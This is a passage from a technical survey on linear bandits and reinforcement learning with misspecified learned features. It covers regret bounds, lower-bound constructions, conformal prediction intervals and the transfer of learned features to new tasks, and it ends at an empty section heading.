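Lattimore and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few queries but has a larger error. It first selects which actions to query, using only their features. A *design* ρ assigns each action a share of the queries, and G = Σ ρ(a)φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ measures how well these shares cover the feature space. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that under the best design, the maximum of φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b) over all actions b is exactly d. A maximum of at most 2d can be achieved with at most 4d log log d + 16 different actions. The algorithm queries each of these actions once and fits a head by least squares, weighted by ρ.

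Misspecification changes the prediction for action b by Σ ρ(a)c(a)φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a). The size of this change is at most ε times the average absolute value of φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a), weighted by ρ(a). That average is at most the root mean square, which equals √(φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b)) ≤ √(2d). Every prediction is therefore within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth, and the true value of the action with the highest prediction is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best action's value.

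With d = 512 and ε = 0.01, the two results give the following numbers.

| Target error | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0.015 | At least 1 trillion for some features |
| 0.02 | At least 4.3 million for some features |
| 0.03 | At least 600 for some features |
| 0.66 | 3,765 are enough for any features |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action whose reward is within 0.66 of the best may be nearly useless. But the lower bound exceeds 3,765 queries only for target errors below about 0.027, so it does not rule out an algorithm that achieves an error of 0.1 with a few thousand queries.

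The lower bound also concerns worst-case features. Lattimore and colleagues note that random directions produce such features with non-negligible probability, but a trained network usually gives similar inputs similar features. They define a measure, r, that depends on the particular features. For a set of queried actions, r is the largest factor by which a head's biggest prediction over all actions can exceed its biggest prediction over the queried ones. A suitable fit to the queried rewards has error at most ε(1 + 2r) on every action. With frozen features, one can compute r by linear programming before observing any outcomes, but the error bound also requires ε.

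Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study a similar factor, the *Lebesgue constant*, which is the most that fitting can magnify a bounded error when there are plenty of random data. For kernel methods, it is generally bounded by the square root of the effective dimension. They show that it grows only logarithmically for some kernels whose features are sine and cosine waves, provided that higher frequencies get less weight. For an ordinary least-squares fit of 513 such waves to evenly spread inputs, a classical formula gives about 3.5, compared with √513 ≈ 23. In the online setting, they reduce the regret due to misspecification to about εT under a separate condition on the kernel. The usual training of a network doesn't ensure that its features behave like these waves. They also point out that even standard kernels on a bounded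 domain don't automatically meet the condition for the logarithmic bound.

### Regret that grows in every round

For a bandit with noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues turn the design into an algorithm called phased elimination. In each phase it chooses actions according to a design for the remaining candidates, fits a head, and drops the actions whose predictions are clearly below the best one. It then doubles the amount of data for the next phase. Over n rounds with k actions, its expected regret is at most a constant times

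√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n.

The first term grows more slowly than n, so the average loss per round due to noise tends to zero. The second term grows at least in proportion to n. For n = 15,000 and ε = 0.01, εn√d is 671 with 20 features and 3,394 with 512. Multiplying by log n raises the figure for 512 features to about 32,600, more than twice the largest possible regret when rewards differ by at most 1. An algorithm that knows ε can avoid the log n factor by allowing for ε when it drops actions. But while n is below about half the number of actions, every algorithm has regret that grows linearly on some problem. With 512 features and 30,001 actions, the lower bound on that regret is 373 over 15,000 rounds.

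Phased elimination needs the same actions to be available throughout. In a contextual bandit the available actions change, and the usual algorithm is LinUCB, which plays the action with the highest sum of prediction and error bar. Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which a small misspecification makes LinUCB fail completely. There are two features, the best head is (½, −½), and the rewards have no noise. In the first half of the run, only one action is available in each round. Its features are (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds, and its rewards are −ε/2 and ε/2 respectively. Each reward differs from the best head's prediction by exactly ε. Ridge regression therefore gives a head close to (−½, ½), with both signs reversed.

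In the second half of the rounds, LinUCB chooses between an action with features (2, 1), which is worth 0.5, and one with features (0, 0), which is worth 0. With ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, it predicts −0.50 for the first action and adds an error bar of 0.37. The total of −0.13 is below the second action's score of 0, so LinUCB plays the second action in all 500,000 remaining rounds and never corrects its estimate.

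To fix this, the algorithm can add ε Σₛ |φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(xₛ)| to the error bar, summing over all past rounds. This extra term is at most ε√t times the A⁻¹-norm of φ(x). In the example it is about 3.0, so the algorithm tries the better action. With this change, the algorithm's regret is of order d√n log n + εn√(d log n).

The repair works only if the user knows ε or an upper bound on it. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) widens its confidence radius by the assumed error bound times √d. It also proves that once this bound exceeds a threshold that depends on the true rewards, the theoretical minimum number of samples is the same as without features. A user who knows that the model is wrong but has no bound on the error is therefore in the same position as a user with no model. Some methods handle unknown ε, but LinUCB can fail when even one action is badly predicted,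 as Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan showed in 2017.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A small approximation error in frozen features usually does little harm in practice. This is consistent with the results above because supervised learning measures average error. If training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the expected squared error of least squares is of order d/n + ε², as Lattimore and colleagues note. The d/n term comes from limited data, and ε² is not multiplied by d.

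This is because least squares is a projection of functions under average squared error. A projection cannot increase the mean square of the error function c, so with unlimited data, the mean square of the shift in the predictions is at most ε². Some predictions may still shift by ε√d, but at most a fraction 1/d of inputs can have a shift that large. With d = 512 and ε = 0.01, at most one input in 512 can have its prediction shifted by 0.23 or more.

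This would hardly show up on a test set, but a bandit, like the robot's planner, picks inputs by optimisation, and the worst overestimates are likely to be among the highest predictions. In the example with nearly perpendicular features, a model that always predicts 0 is wrong only about the one action worth choosing. Features from earlier tasks have the same weakness if only their average error is known.

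### Longer decisions

Du and colleagues showed that a sequence of decisions can make the problem harder still. In their example, an agent walks down a binary tree with H levels, going left or right at each step. One leaf gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. The agent knows the tree but not which leaf has the reward, so it has to try a large share of the 2^(H−1) leaves.

Nearly perpendicular features for the states make this task look easy to approximate. For every *policy*, meaning a rule that picks an action in each state, some head predicts the expected future reward to within ε. Even so, any algorithm that finds a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9 needs at least a constant times

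min{number of states, 2^H, exp(dε²/16)}

*Trajectories* are complete runs from start to finish. Once d is large enough for the last quantity to exceed 2^H, the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon H.

The theorem's bound is weak for small, accurate heads. With d = 512 features and an error of ε = 0.01, the exponential is only 1.003. For a tree with 20 levels and ε = 0.1, the bound reaches 2²⁰, about a million, only if there are at least 22,000 features. Du and colleagues argue that the last layers of modern networks are often large, but people who fit linear heads to frozen features usually choose small ones.

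The same bound holds for features that predict each transition probability to within ε. This is a weak form of accuracy, because an error of 0.01 per state can add up to a completely wrong distribution when there are thousands of possible next states. If the errors summed over all next states are small, earlier algorithms still work with a manageable number of samples.

Another of their theorems does apply to small heads. Suppose some head picks the best action in every state by a clear margin, but the features may not predict future rewards. With H levels and d features, finding a policy within ¼ of the best can then take on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} trajectories, which is about a million when H and d are both 20. An agent that could watch an expert would need far fewer, because it could learn the right actions directly.

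Lattimore and colleagues recover a positive result when a simulator can start from any state and action. They assume that the features predict the future reward of every policy to within ε, and that a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, with γ < 1. Their algorithm estimates future rewards by simulation for the actions in a design, uses a linear head to extend the estimates to all states, and repeatedly improves the policy. The final policy's total reward is within a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)² of the best. For d = 20, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this expression is 4.5, and the largest possible total reward is 10. For γ = 0.99, it is 447 and the largest possible total is 100, so the guarantee rules out no policy.

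### When is the error harmless?

A bandit algorithm doesn't need accurate predictions if they still rank the best action first. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) assume in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* that the best action's expected reward is always at least Δ higher than any other action's. If the error ε is below about Δ/√d, their algorithm's regret stays below a constant of order d²/Δ with high probability, however long it runs.

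The DS-OFUL algorithm works like LinUCB but fits the head only to observations whose feature vectors have length at least Γ in the A⁻¹ norm. Each such observation adds substantial information about its direction, so there are at most on the order of d/Γ² of them, up to a logarithmic factor. This limits the ε√t term, because t now counts only the observations in the fit. With Γ near Δ/√d, the error bars eventually become narrow enough that any action whose outcome is left out of the fit must be the best one. A matching lower bound shows that when ε is above about Δ/√d and there are more actions than rounds, regret grows by Δ in every round on some problems.

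In a simulation with 16 features, ε = 0.02 and Δ ≈ 0.18, average regret over 10,000 rounds was 236 for DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 and 405 for LinUCB. With Γ = 0.13, DS-OFUL discarded too much data and its regret rose to 1,790. The repaired LinUCB of Lattimore and colleagues had regret of 433 and took more than seven hours, compared with 15 seconds for ordinary LinUCB. With its constants included, the theorem would require ε below about 0.00007 here, so the experiment supports the idea of selecting data more than it supports the theorem.

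Zhang and colleagues also measured the error of real frozen features, which is rarely done. They used ResNet-18, a network trained on other images, to compute 512 features for each of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They then fitted a single head to predict 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and counted the photographs whose error was below various limits.

| Largest error allowed | Cats | Dogs | Share of all photographs |
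|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12,500 | 12,500 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10,316 | 10,511 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 3,182 | 3,248 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 2,408 | 2,442 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 1,886 | 1,905 | 15% |

In the bandit problem, the algorithm sees one cat and one dog and earns 1 for choosing the cat. The gap Δ is 1, so Δ/√d is 0.044. Even without the theorem's constants, more than four-fifths of the photographs violate this condition. A head that minimised the largest error instead of the average squared error would do better on this measure, but Zhang and colleagues did not fit one. They ran their bandits only on photographs that met a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, no value of Γ gave results as good as those with the smaller limits.

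Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, assume that some head's prediction for each action is wrong by at most ρ times the amount by which that action falls short of the best. Worse actions may therefore have larger errors, but the prediction for the best action must be exactly right. Misspecification then adds regret only in proportion to the regret the algorithm already has, and total regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

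The proof for LinUCB requires ρ to be at most of order 1/(d√log T), and the proof for a version of phased elimination requires it to be at most 1/(16√d). With 20 features, 15,000 rounds, noise of 0.1 and vectors of length at most 1, these limits are about 0.002 and 0.014. The condition allows larger errors for worse actions, but even an action that is 0.5 worse than the best may then have an error of at most 0.001 for LinUCB or 0.007 for phased elimination.

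Sparsity may also help. In *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, Dong and Yang (2023) assume that only s of the head's d weights are nonzero. Without noise, their algorithm predicts every reward to within 4ε. The number of queries it needs is of order (1/ε)ˢ times the number of ways to choose s features from d, which for fixed s is polynomial rather than exponential in d. But for s = 2, d = 512 and ε = 0.01, their upper bound is 21 billion queries. They also show that the number of queries must grow exponentially with s to achieve errors much smaller than sε.

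Sparsity is also an awkward assumption for neural features, because whether the head is sparse depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce. Rotating the feature vectors and the head together leaves every prediction unchanged, but it usually turns a head with two nonzero weights into one with hundreds.

In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2023; final version 2026) ask whether the fitted head ranks the best action first, whatever mixture of actions the data come from. They put no limit on the size of the error. One can check this condition by finding, for every set of d actions with linearly independent features, the head that fits their true rewards exactly. The condition holds if and only if all these heads rank the best action first, because any least-squares fit without noise is a weighted average of them.

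If the condition also holds for all rewards close to the true ones, unmodified LinUCB has regret of order d√T. Under the same assumption, regret is of order √T for a simpler algorithm that tries a random action with probability 1/√t and otherwise plays the action with the highest prediction. Banerjee and Gopalan prove similar results for contextual bandits with finitely many contexts, where one head must rank the best action first in every context, and for a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from a fixed policy's data. These results help explain why poor value estimates can still lead to good decisions. But nobody can check the condition in advance, because it depends on the true rewards, and with 100 actions and 20 features there are more than 10²⁰ sets to examine.

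In their simplest example, two actions have a single feature, equal to 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The true rewards are 20 and 18. The best head has a weight of 9.5 and predicts 28.5 and 9.5, so the largest error, ε, is 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the true rewards. Yet every head with a positive weight ranks the first action higher, and LinUCB plays that action in every round, with no regret.

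The confidence interval for the second action is still badly wrong. After 1,000 rounds the estimated head is 6.67, which fits the first action's reward. With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, λ = 1 and S = 9.5, the interval for the second action runs from 6.56 to 6.77, although that action's true reward is 18. More rounds only narrow the interval. Adding the terms for ε = 8.5 widens it to run from −4.8 to 18.1, which just includes the true reward.

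The other favourable conditions don't make the ordinary intervals correct either. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, the ellipsoid contains a head that predicts the best action's reward exactly but can be wrong about worse actions, and the error bars don't allow for that error. When its assumptions hold, DS-OFUL's larger radius allows for ε in the error bar for the best head's prediction, but the true reward can differ from that prediction by another ε.

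## Can a learner measure how wrong its features are?

Most methods of correcting for misspecified features need an upper bound on ε. A validation set works well for estimating the average error. If the noise variance σ² is known, subtracting it from the mean squared prediction error leaves the mean squared error of the head itself. A few thousand held-out outcomes are enough to estimate this accurately.

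But ε is the largest error at any input, and held-out data cannot bound the error at untested inputs, as with the robot's features. The error is hard to measure even at a single input, because each outcome combines the head's error with noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, distinguishing an error of 0.01 from zero takes about 400 observations of the same input, and inputs such as photographs rarely repeat.

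Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, grouped 20,000 rated web search results into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an action with 50 features. The reward was the cluster's average rating on a scale from 0 to 4. A linear regression's predictions were off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst. Computing the largest error required ratings from all 500 clusters, which a bandit algorithm doesn't have at the start.

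### One wrongly modelled action

Ghosh and colleagues consider any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, whenever rewards are exactly linear in the features. They prove that every such algorithm has regret proportional to T on some problem where only one action's reward departs from the linear model, by a large amount.

Suppose there are 5,001 actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The reward is 1 with probability 0.5 for the best action and 0.4 for each of the others, and a linear model fits these probabilities exactly. An algorithm with a regret of 500 over 15,000 rounds takes inferior actions 5,000 times on average. There are 5,000 inferior actions, so it takes at least one of them no more than once on average. The probability that it takes that action two or more times is then at most one half.

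If the neglected action's probability is raised to 0.7 and nothing else changes, that action becomes the best. The algorithm can detect the change only by trying the action. One try now gives 0 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, and 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, so each outcome is at least half as likely as before. The algorithm therefore still tries the action at most once with probability at least one quarter, and in that case it loses at least 0.2 in almost every round. Its overall expected regret is therefore at least 750.

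With 100 times as many rounds and ten times as many actions, an algorithm whose regret grows as √T would have a regret of 5,000 on the linear problem but at least 75,000 on the altered one. The number of actions in the construction must grow as √T, because an algorithm with only a few actions can try each one often enough that it doesn't need the features.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose a test for linearity. Their algorithm takes d + 1 actions k times each and fits a head to the outcomes of the first d. It then compares the head's confidence interval for the last action with one computed from that action's own outcomes. If the intervals overlap, it runs a linear bandit. Otherwise it runs UCB, a standard algorithm that ignores features and has regret of order √(NT) for N actions. On the search data, the test detected the nonlinearity with k = 70, which took 3,570 rounds. With k = 10, the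 intervals were too wide to detect it, so the algorithm ran the linear bandit, which performed badly.

The guarantee for this test holds only when errors are widespread, meaning that a head fitted to almost any d actions mispredicts almost any other action by a fixed amount. If the model is wrong about only one of 500 actions, a random choice of 51 actions includes that action about one time in ten, so a model with a large ε can still pass the test.

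### What a Lipschitz constant would add

Knowing how quickly the error can change between inputs would turn sampled errors into a uniform bound. Let c(x) be the head's error at x, and suppose that it changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ between any two inputs. If every possible input lies within a distance r of a tested one, then

ε ≤ max |c(xᵢ)| + Lr,

where the maximum is over the tested inputs. Suppose each input coordinate lies between 0 and 1, L is 1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Ten test values per coordinate give r = 0.05, so errors of at most 0.01 at the tested points guarantee that ε is at most 0.06. As with the robot, the number of tests grows tenfold with each coordinate.

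L has to account for how steeply both the network and the true function can change. Spectral normalisation can limit the network's steepness, but the limit for the true function is an assumption. Data can refute that assumption by showing a steeper change, but cannot confirm it, because the function may have a narrow spike between the tested points.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) use such constants in a control guarantee in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*. Their robot arm is stable if a learned function of its state keeps decreasing, with a margin that allows for errors in the learned dynamics. The margin is the dynamics error times the function's gradient. Spectral normalisation keeps the gradient below about 600 in the region they consider, so a dynamics error of 0.01 could require a margin of 6. The normalisation does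 not limit the dynamics error itself.

### Adapting to an unknown error

An algorithm can still achieve nearly the best possible regret without knowing ε. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* that it does not appear possible to estimate ε without knowing the true mean rewards, so their algorithm tries several guesses at once.

Their regret bound uses a milder measure of error, ε_T. A head's error under this measure is the square root of the average, over all T rounds, of its largest squared error among the actions available in each round. ε_T is this value for the best head. A head that is wrong by 0.5 in one round out of 100 and exactly right otherwise has a largest error of 0.5, but an error of only 0.05 under this measure. If an action is always available and always badly predicted, averaging over rounds does not reduce the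 effect of its error.

Over T rounds, the algorithm runs about log T *base learners*, tuned to errors of e⁻¹, e⁻² and so on. For 15,000 rounds there are nine, tuned to errors from 0.37 down to 0.0001. Each base learner predicts rewards by regression and draws actions at random, favouring those with high predicted rewards while keeping some variety in their feature vectors. A learner tuned to a larger error relies less on its predictions and explores more. A *master* algorithm, itself a bandit with the base learners as its actions, chooses which one to follow in each round.

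Base learners get data only when the master follows them, so a good one that starts badly might never recover. To compensate, each base learner gives more weight to observations from rounds when the master had a low probability of following that learner. This can multiply the part of its regret that comes from noise by √ρ, where 1/ρ is the lowest probability the master has ever given it. Foster and colleagues chose a master whose regret bound contains a negative term of the same size, so the two cancel. The part of the regret due to misspecification doesn't grow with ρ, so the master can be tuned without knowing ε_T.

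For linear models, total regret is at most a constant times

d√T log T + ε_T√d T.

The second term is the usual √d penalty for misspecification, which is again 671 for d = 20, ε_T = 0.01 and 15,000 rounds. The first term is about 23,600. Losses in this setting range from −1 to 1, so regret cannot exceed 30,000, and the bound is not much lower than that. After a million rounds, the first term is 276,000 and the second is 44,700, while the maximum possible regret is 2 million. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) gives another adaptive algorithm, for finitely many actions and contexts from a fixed distribution.

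These algorithms control regret but don't provide a confidence set. The master's eventual choice of base learner isn't an estimate of ε, because a large error at a rarely tried action hardly affects the algorithm's rewards.

The example with 5,001 actions shows why no method can fill this gap with narrow intervals. Suppose a method produces intervals shorter than 0.3 that contain the true reward 95 percent of the time when rewards are linear. In the linear problem, with probability at least 0.45, the algorithm tries the neglected action at most once and that action's interval contains 0.4. Such an interval is too short to also contain 0.7. If the action's true reward is 0.7, this still happens with probability at least 0.225, so the supposed 95 percent interval misses the true reward more than a fifth of the time. An interval that is valid in both cases has to be wide even when the features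 are perfect.

### When the fit depends on the algorithm's choices

When features are misspecified, the head fitted by least squares depends on the contexts in which the algorithm tried each action. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that LinUCB may therefore never settle on one policy. Guo and Xu first pointed out this problem in the 2025 version of the paper.

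In their example, the input x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action has a mean reward of 1/2 and the other 1/12, whatever the input. LinUCB predicts each action's reward as a multiple of x, with no constant term, so it cannot represent these constant rewards. Guo and Xu made it choose each action with probability at least 0.01. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds, the fitted slopes and the probabilities of choosing an action at x = −4 each formed two separate groups.

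The slopes determine which action LinUCB chooses at each input, and these choices determine the next slopes. Two patterns of choices produce slopes that lead to the same choices again. The table shows the slopes and predictions for each pattern, leaving out noise and the ridge penalty.

| | Mostly picks the better action at x = −4 | Mostly picks the better action at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for the better action | −0.12 | 0.41 |
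| Slope for the worse action | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Predictions at x = −4 (better, worse) | 0.50, −0.28 | −1.65, 0.08 |
| Predictions at x = 1 (better, worse) | −0.12, 0.07 | 0.41, −0.02 |

Either way, LinUCB mostly picks the worse action at the other input and loses about 0.21 per round. The pattern depends on chance events early in the run, and more data only narrow the error bars around the resulting slopes.

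Guo and Xu propose estimating the head that least squares would find if the algorithm had tried the action at every input, because this head doesn't depend on the algorithm's choices. They weight each observation by 1/π, where π is the probability that the algorithm would choose that action at that moment. An action that had a 1 percent chance counts 100 times when it is chosen, which on average makes up for the 99 times it isn't. In the example, the weighted slope for the better action tends to −0.09 in both patterns.

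The confidence interval also requires the estimate to be approximately normal, which in turn requires the choice probabilities to stabilise. This means that for each action there is a fixed sequence rₜ and a function ρ(x) such that the average difference between rₜ/πₜ(x) and ρ(x) tends to zero. LinUCB violates this condition in the example. The weighted estimate is still centred on the right value, but its spread depends on which pattern the run falls into, so its distribution isn't normal.

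Standard bandit algorithms that ignore the input can meet the condition, and so can algorithms whose choice probabilities change smoothly enough with the predicted rewards. The probability of choosing an action may fall towards zero, as long as it falls more slowly than 1/t. Guo and Xu report reliable coverage in simulations, including one based on data from HeartSteps V1, a mobile health study.

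Their intervals are valid for large samples and concern the best linear fit, which can be far from the actual rewards. In the example, the best fit for the better action predicts −0.09 at x = 1, where the actual reward is 0.5. The same weighting can also estimate the average reward of a fixed policy without a reward model. Neither result bounds ε.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides coverage whether or not the features are any good. It aims to cover the next outcome, noise included, instead of the true head or the expected outcome. The *split conformal* version has four steps:

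1. Train the features and the head on one part of the data, in any way.
2. Compute the absolute prediction errors on n other observations, called the calibration set.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

The interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration data and the new observation are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1).

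Suppose the calibration errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.40. For 80 percent coverage, k is 8 and the interval extends 0.15 to either side of the prediction. For 90 percent, k is 9 and the interval extends 0.40 to either side. For 95 percent, k is 10, which exceeds the number of errors, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95 percent interval requires at least 19 calibration points.

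The method works even with the feature that memorised 100 coin tosses, because the calibration outcomes were not used in training. At new inputs where that feature equals 1, the head predicts 0.99, but the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. About half the calibration errors are therefore 0.01 and the other half 1.99. A 90 percent interval runs from −1.00 to 2.98 and includes both possible outcomes.

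### What the intervals leave out

Conformal prediction does not produce a set of plausible heads, so a planner like that of Lew and colleagues cannot use it to simulate a whole path with one head at a time, and a bandit cannot use it to identify the actions that would be most informative about the head. The intervals also stay at least as wide as the noise requires. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the half-width of a constant-width 95 percent interval cannot stay below 0.20 in the long run, however much data there is, whereas error bars for the expected outcome can shrink to zero if the features are realizable.

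The coverage is *marginal*, meaning it is an average over inputs and calibration sets. A 90 percent interval could contain every outcome at nine-tenths of the inputs and none at the rest. With few calibration points, coverage can also vary widely between calibration sets. In the example with nine errors, if the errors have a continuous distribution, there is a 7 percent chance of drawing a calibration set whose interval covers less than 60 percent of new outcomes instead of the intended 80 percent.

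Choosing inputs by their predictions breaks exchangeability. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0, and the predictions have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.1. A 90 percent interval extends 0.16 to either side of the prediction. It misses the true value 10 percent of the time for an action picked at random, but 99 percent of the time for the action with the highest prediction.

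Last-layer uncertainty can help decide where the intervals should be wider. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, train a network to predict both the outcome and its noise variance h²(x). They then compute

v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), where Σ = (λI + Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/h²(xᵢ))⁻¹.

The second part of v(x) is the uncertainty about the head, computed with less weight on noisy observations. The method divides each held-out calibration error by √v(x), finds q as before, and reports the prediction plus or minus q√v(x). The last layer affects the relative widths of the intervals, and the calibration errors set their overall scale. This scale replaces β and doesn't require realizability or a bound on the head's length.

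On eight standard regression datasets, CLAPS intervals contained 89.8 percent of outcomes, against a target of 90 percent. They were 1.3 percent narrower than intervals from the same method without the last-layer term. Constant-width intervals were 16.8 percent wider than those without the term, so most of the reduction in width came from predicting the noise. For the 20 percent of test points farthest from the training data in feature space, adding the last-layer term hardly changed the average width but raised coverage by half a percentage point.

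Marginal coverage can hide low coverage in part of the input space. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, constant-width intervals covered 89.9 percent of outcomes overall but only 84.0 percent in a region with little training data. CLAPS covered 89.9 percent in that region, but the version without the last-layer term covered 90.2 percent, so that term was not responsible for the improvement. Kim and colleagues note that the last-layer term is also vulnerable to feature collapse.

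### Conformal error bars in controllers

A robot's successive errors depend on one another and change as the wind changes or the model learns. *Online conformal prediction* handles this by adjusting the threshold q after every prediction. If the error exceeds q, q rises by η(1 − α), where η is the step size. Otherwise, q falls by ηα. When α = 0.1, each rise is nine times as large as each fall.

If no error exceeds B, the share of hits after K updates differs from 1 − α by at most (B + η)/(ηK), however the errors depend on one another. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.011 after 1,000 updates, but 1.1 after ten, which allows any share of hits. Even in the long run, the misses may all come when they do the most harm.

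In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), Cherenson and Panagou use this method with a quadcopter model whose network keeps learning in all its layers. The controller needs a bound on the model's acceleration error, but it measures only the state. Their error score is therefore the largest gap between actual and predicted motion that builds up over any part of the last planning horizon. Each score is available only after the horizon has passed, so they keep a separate threshold for each step of the horizon and update them in turn.

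A bound on the accumulated error also limits the error at each moment if the model's error changes over time at a rate of at most L_d. An error that peaks at height h then accumulates to at least h²/(2L_d), provided the horizon is long enough, so if the accumulated error is at most q, its peak is at most √(2L_d q). Under this assumption, and if the controller can always find a safe command for the current limit, the long-run share of planning horizons in which the robot stays safe is at least 1 − α.

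In a simulated flight between obstacles in changing wind, the limits held 98.8 percent of the time, above the 90 percent target, and the quadcopter reached its goal. Limits from a disturbance observer, a standard control method, held 50 percent of the time, and the quadcopter crashed. When Cherenson and Panagou froze the network at its earlier weights, the limits still held 94 percent of the time, but the model was so inaccurate that the safety margins were too wide for the quadcopter to fit through the gap.

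The flight was too short to test the long-run theorem. It lasted 5 seconds, and the controller ran at 20 steps per second with a ten-step horizon. If the thresholds update at the same rate, each of the ten gets at most ten updates. The simulated forces also include random noise, and if the simulator draws new noise at each step, no fixed L_d limits how fast the error changes.

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) train a network during flight to predict disturbances such as wind, and use conformal intervals to set the margin in a control barrier function. They give recent calibration errors more weight than old ones. They state that the intervals keep their full coverage, but the general theorem for such weights (Barber and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a term from the guaranteed coverage for how far the data are from exchangeable.

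In six simulated settings with online learning, the intervals contained the true disturbance 57 to 67 percent of the time, against a target of 60 percent. Pan and colleagues chose this low target because wider intervals made the controller too cautious at the start. They observed no collisions. In a hardware test with a 90 percent target, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

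These intervals rely on estimating the true disturbance from differences between successive measured states. Pan and colleagues also derive a limit that avoids this approximation. If the error in the predicted state is at most q, the error in the predicted disturbance is at most

(L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q.

L_t and L_h bound how quickly the true and learned disturbances change with the state, and l_t and l_h bound how quickly the true and predicted states change over time. The first part of the bound remains even if the state predictions are perfect. In a simulation with one obstacle and a changing disturbance, using this bound increased the robot's average distance to the obstacle from 0.36 to 2.62 metres.

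They also tested a controller that learns a linear head on fixed, hand-chosen features. With careful tuning and features that matched the form of the disturbance, it kept the robot safe around one obstacle when the disturbance had constant strength. When the strength varied, so that the true head kept changing, the robot spent 42.5 percent of the time closer to the obstacle than the safety limit allowed.

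## Do features learned on earlier tasks carry a guarantee to a new task?

Features learned on earlier tasks carry a guarantee to a new task only if some linear head on them fits it. Lew and colleagues assumed that such a head exists for their robot. In other theorems, an approximate version of this assumption follows from what the tasks have in common.

### What the tasks must share

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider M source tasks with n₁ observations each and a target task with only n₂. In every task, the outcome is θᵀφ*(x) plus Gaussian noise. All tasks share the true feature map φ*, but each has its own head θ. The learner first fits a feature map and M heads jointly by minimising the squared error on all the source data, then freezes the map and fits a new head to the target data by least squares.

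In the simplest case, each feature is a weighted sum of D input coordinates. Up to constants and logarithms, the mean squared error of the target predictions, not counting noise in the outcomes, is then at most

σ² · (dD/(c n₁M) + d/n₂).

The first term is the error from learning the features, and it shrinks as the total number of source observations, n₁M, grows. The second is the usual error from fitting d weights to n₂ observations.

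The constant c measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. In every direction of input space, each source task's inputs must have at least c times the variance of the target's inputs. Together, the source heads must also cover all d directions about equally. If every source task ignored one of the true features, the source data would not reveal it, and the learned features would fail on a target task that depended on it.

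Suppose D = 1,000, d = 20 and σ = 0.1, with 100 source tasks of 10,000 observations each and 200 target observations. If c = 1, the feature term is 0.0002 and the head term is 0.001, so the typical error is about 0.035, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the source tasks, the 200 target observations could not determine the 1,000 weights. But if the target inputs have 50 times the source variance in some direction, c is 0.02 and the feature term rises to 0.01. The bound's leading terms then give a typical error of at least 0.1, however many target observations there are.

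These figures are averages over random target heads. For the least favourable head, the feature part of the bound is 22 times larger in this example, even with c = 1. The theorem also requires n₁ to be well above D, so each source task must have enough data to be learned on its own.

The coverage conditions replace a weaker assumption from earlier work, that tasks are drawn at random from some distribution. Du and colleagues point out that this assumption alone is not enough to make full use of the source data. In a known counterexample, the error falls no faster than 1/M, even with unlimited data per task. Yuan and Doan's coverage limit has the same problem.

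For neural networks and other nonlinear feature maps, the bound replaces dD with a measure of the complexity of the whole feature class. In this case, the theorem requires the inputs in all tasks to have the same distribution. This fits tasks such as detecting different objects in photographs from one collection, but it rules out a target task with a different kind of photograph. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best fit in the whole class.

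Even when all these conditions hold, the result bounds only an average error, so it guarantees little for an algorithm that chooses its own inputs.

### What it costs to learn features while exploring

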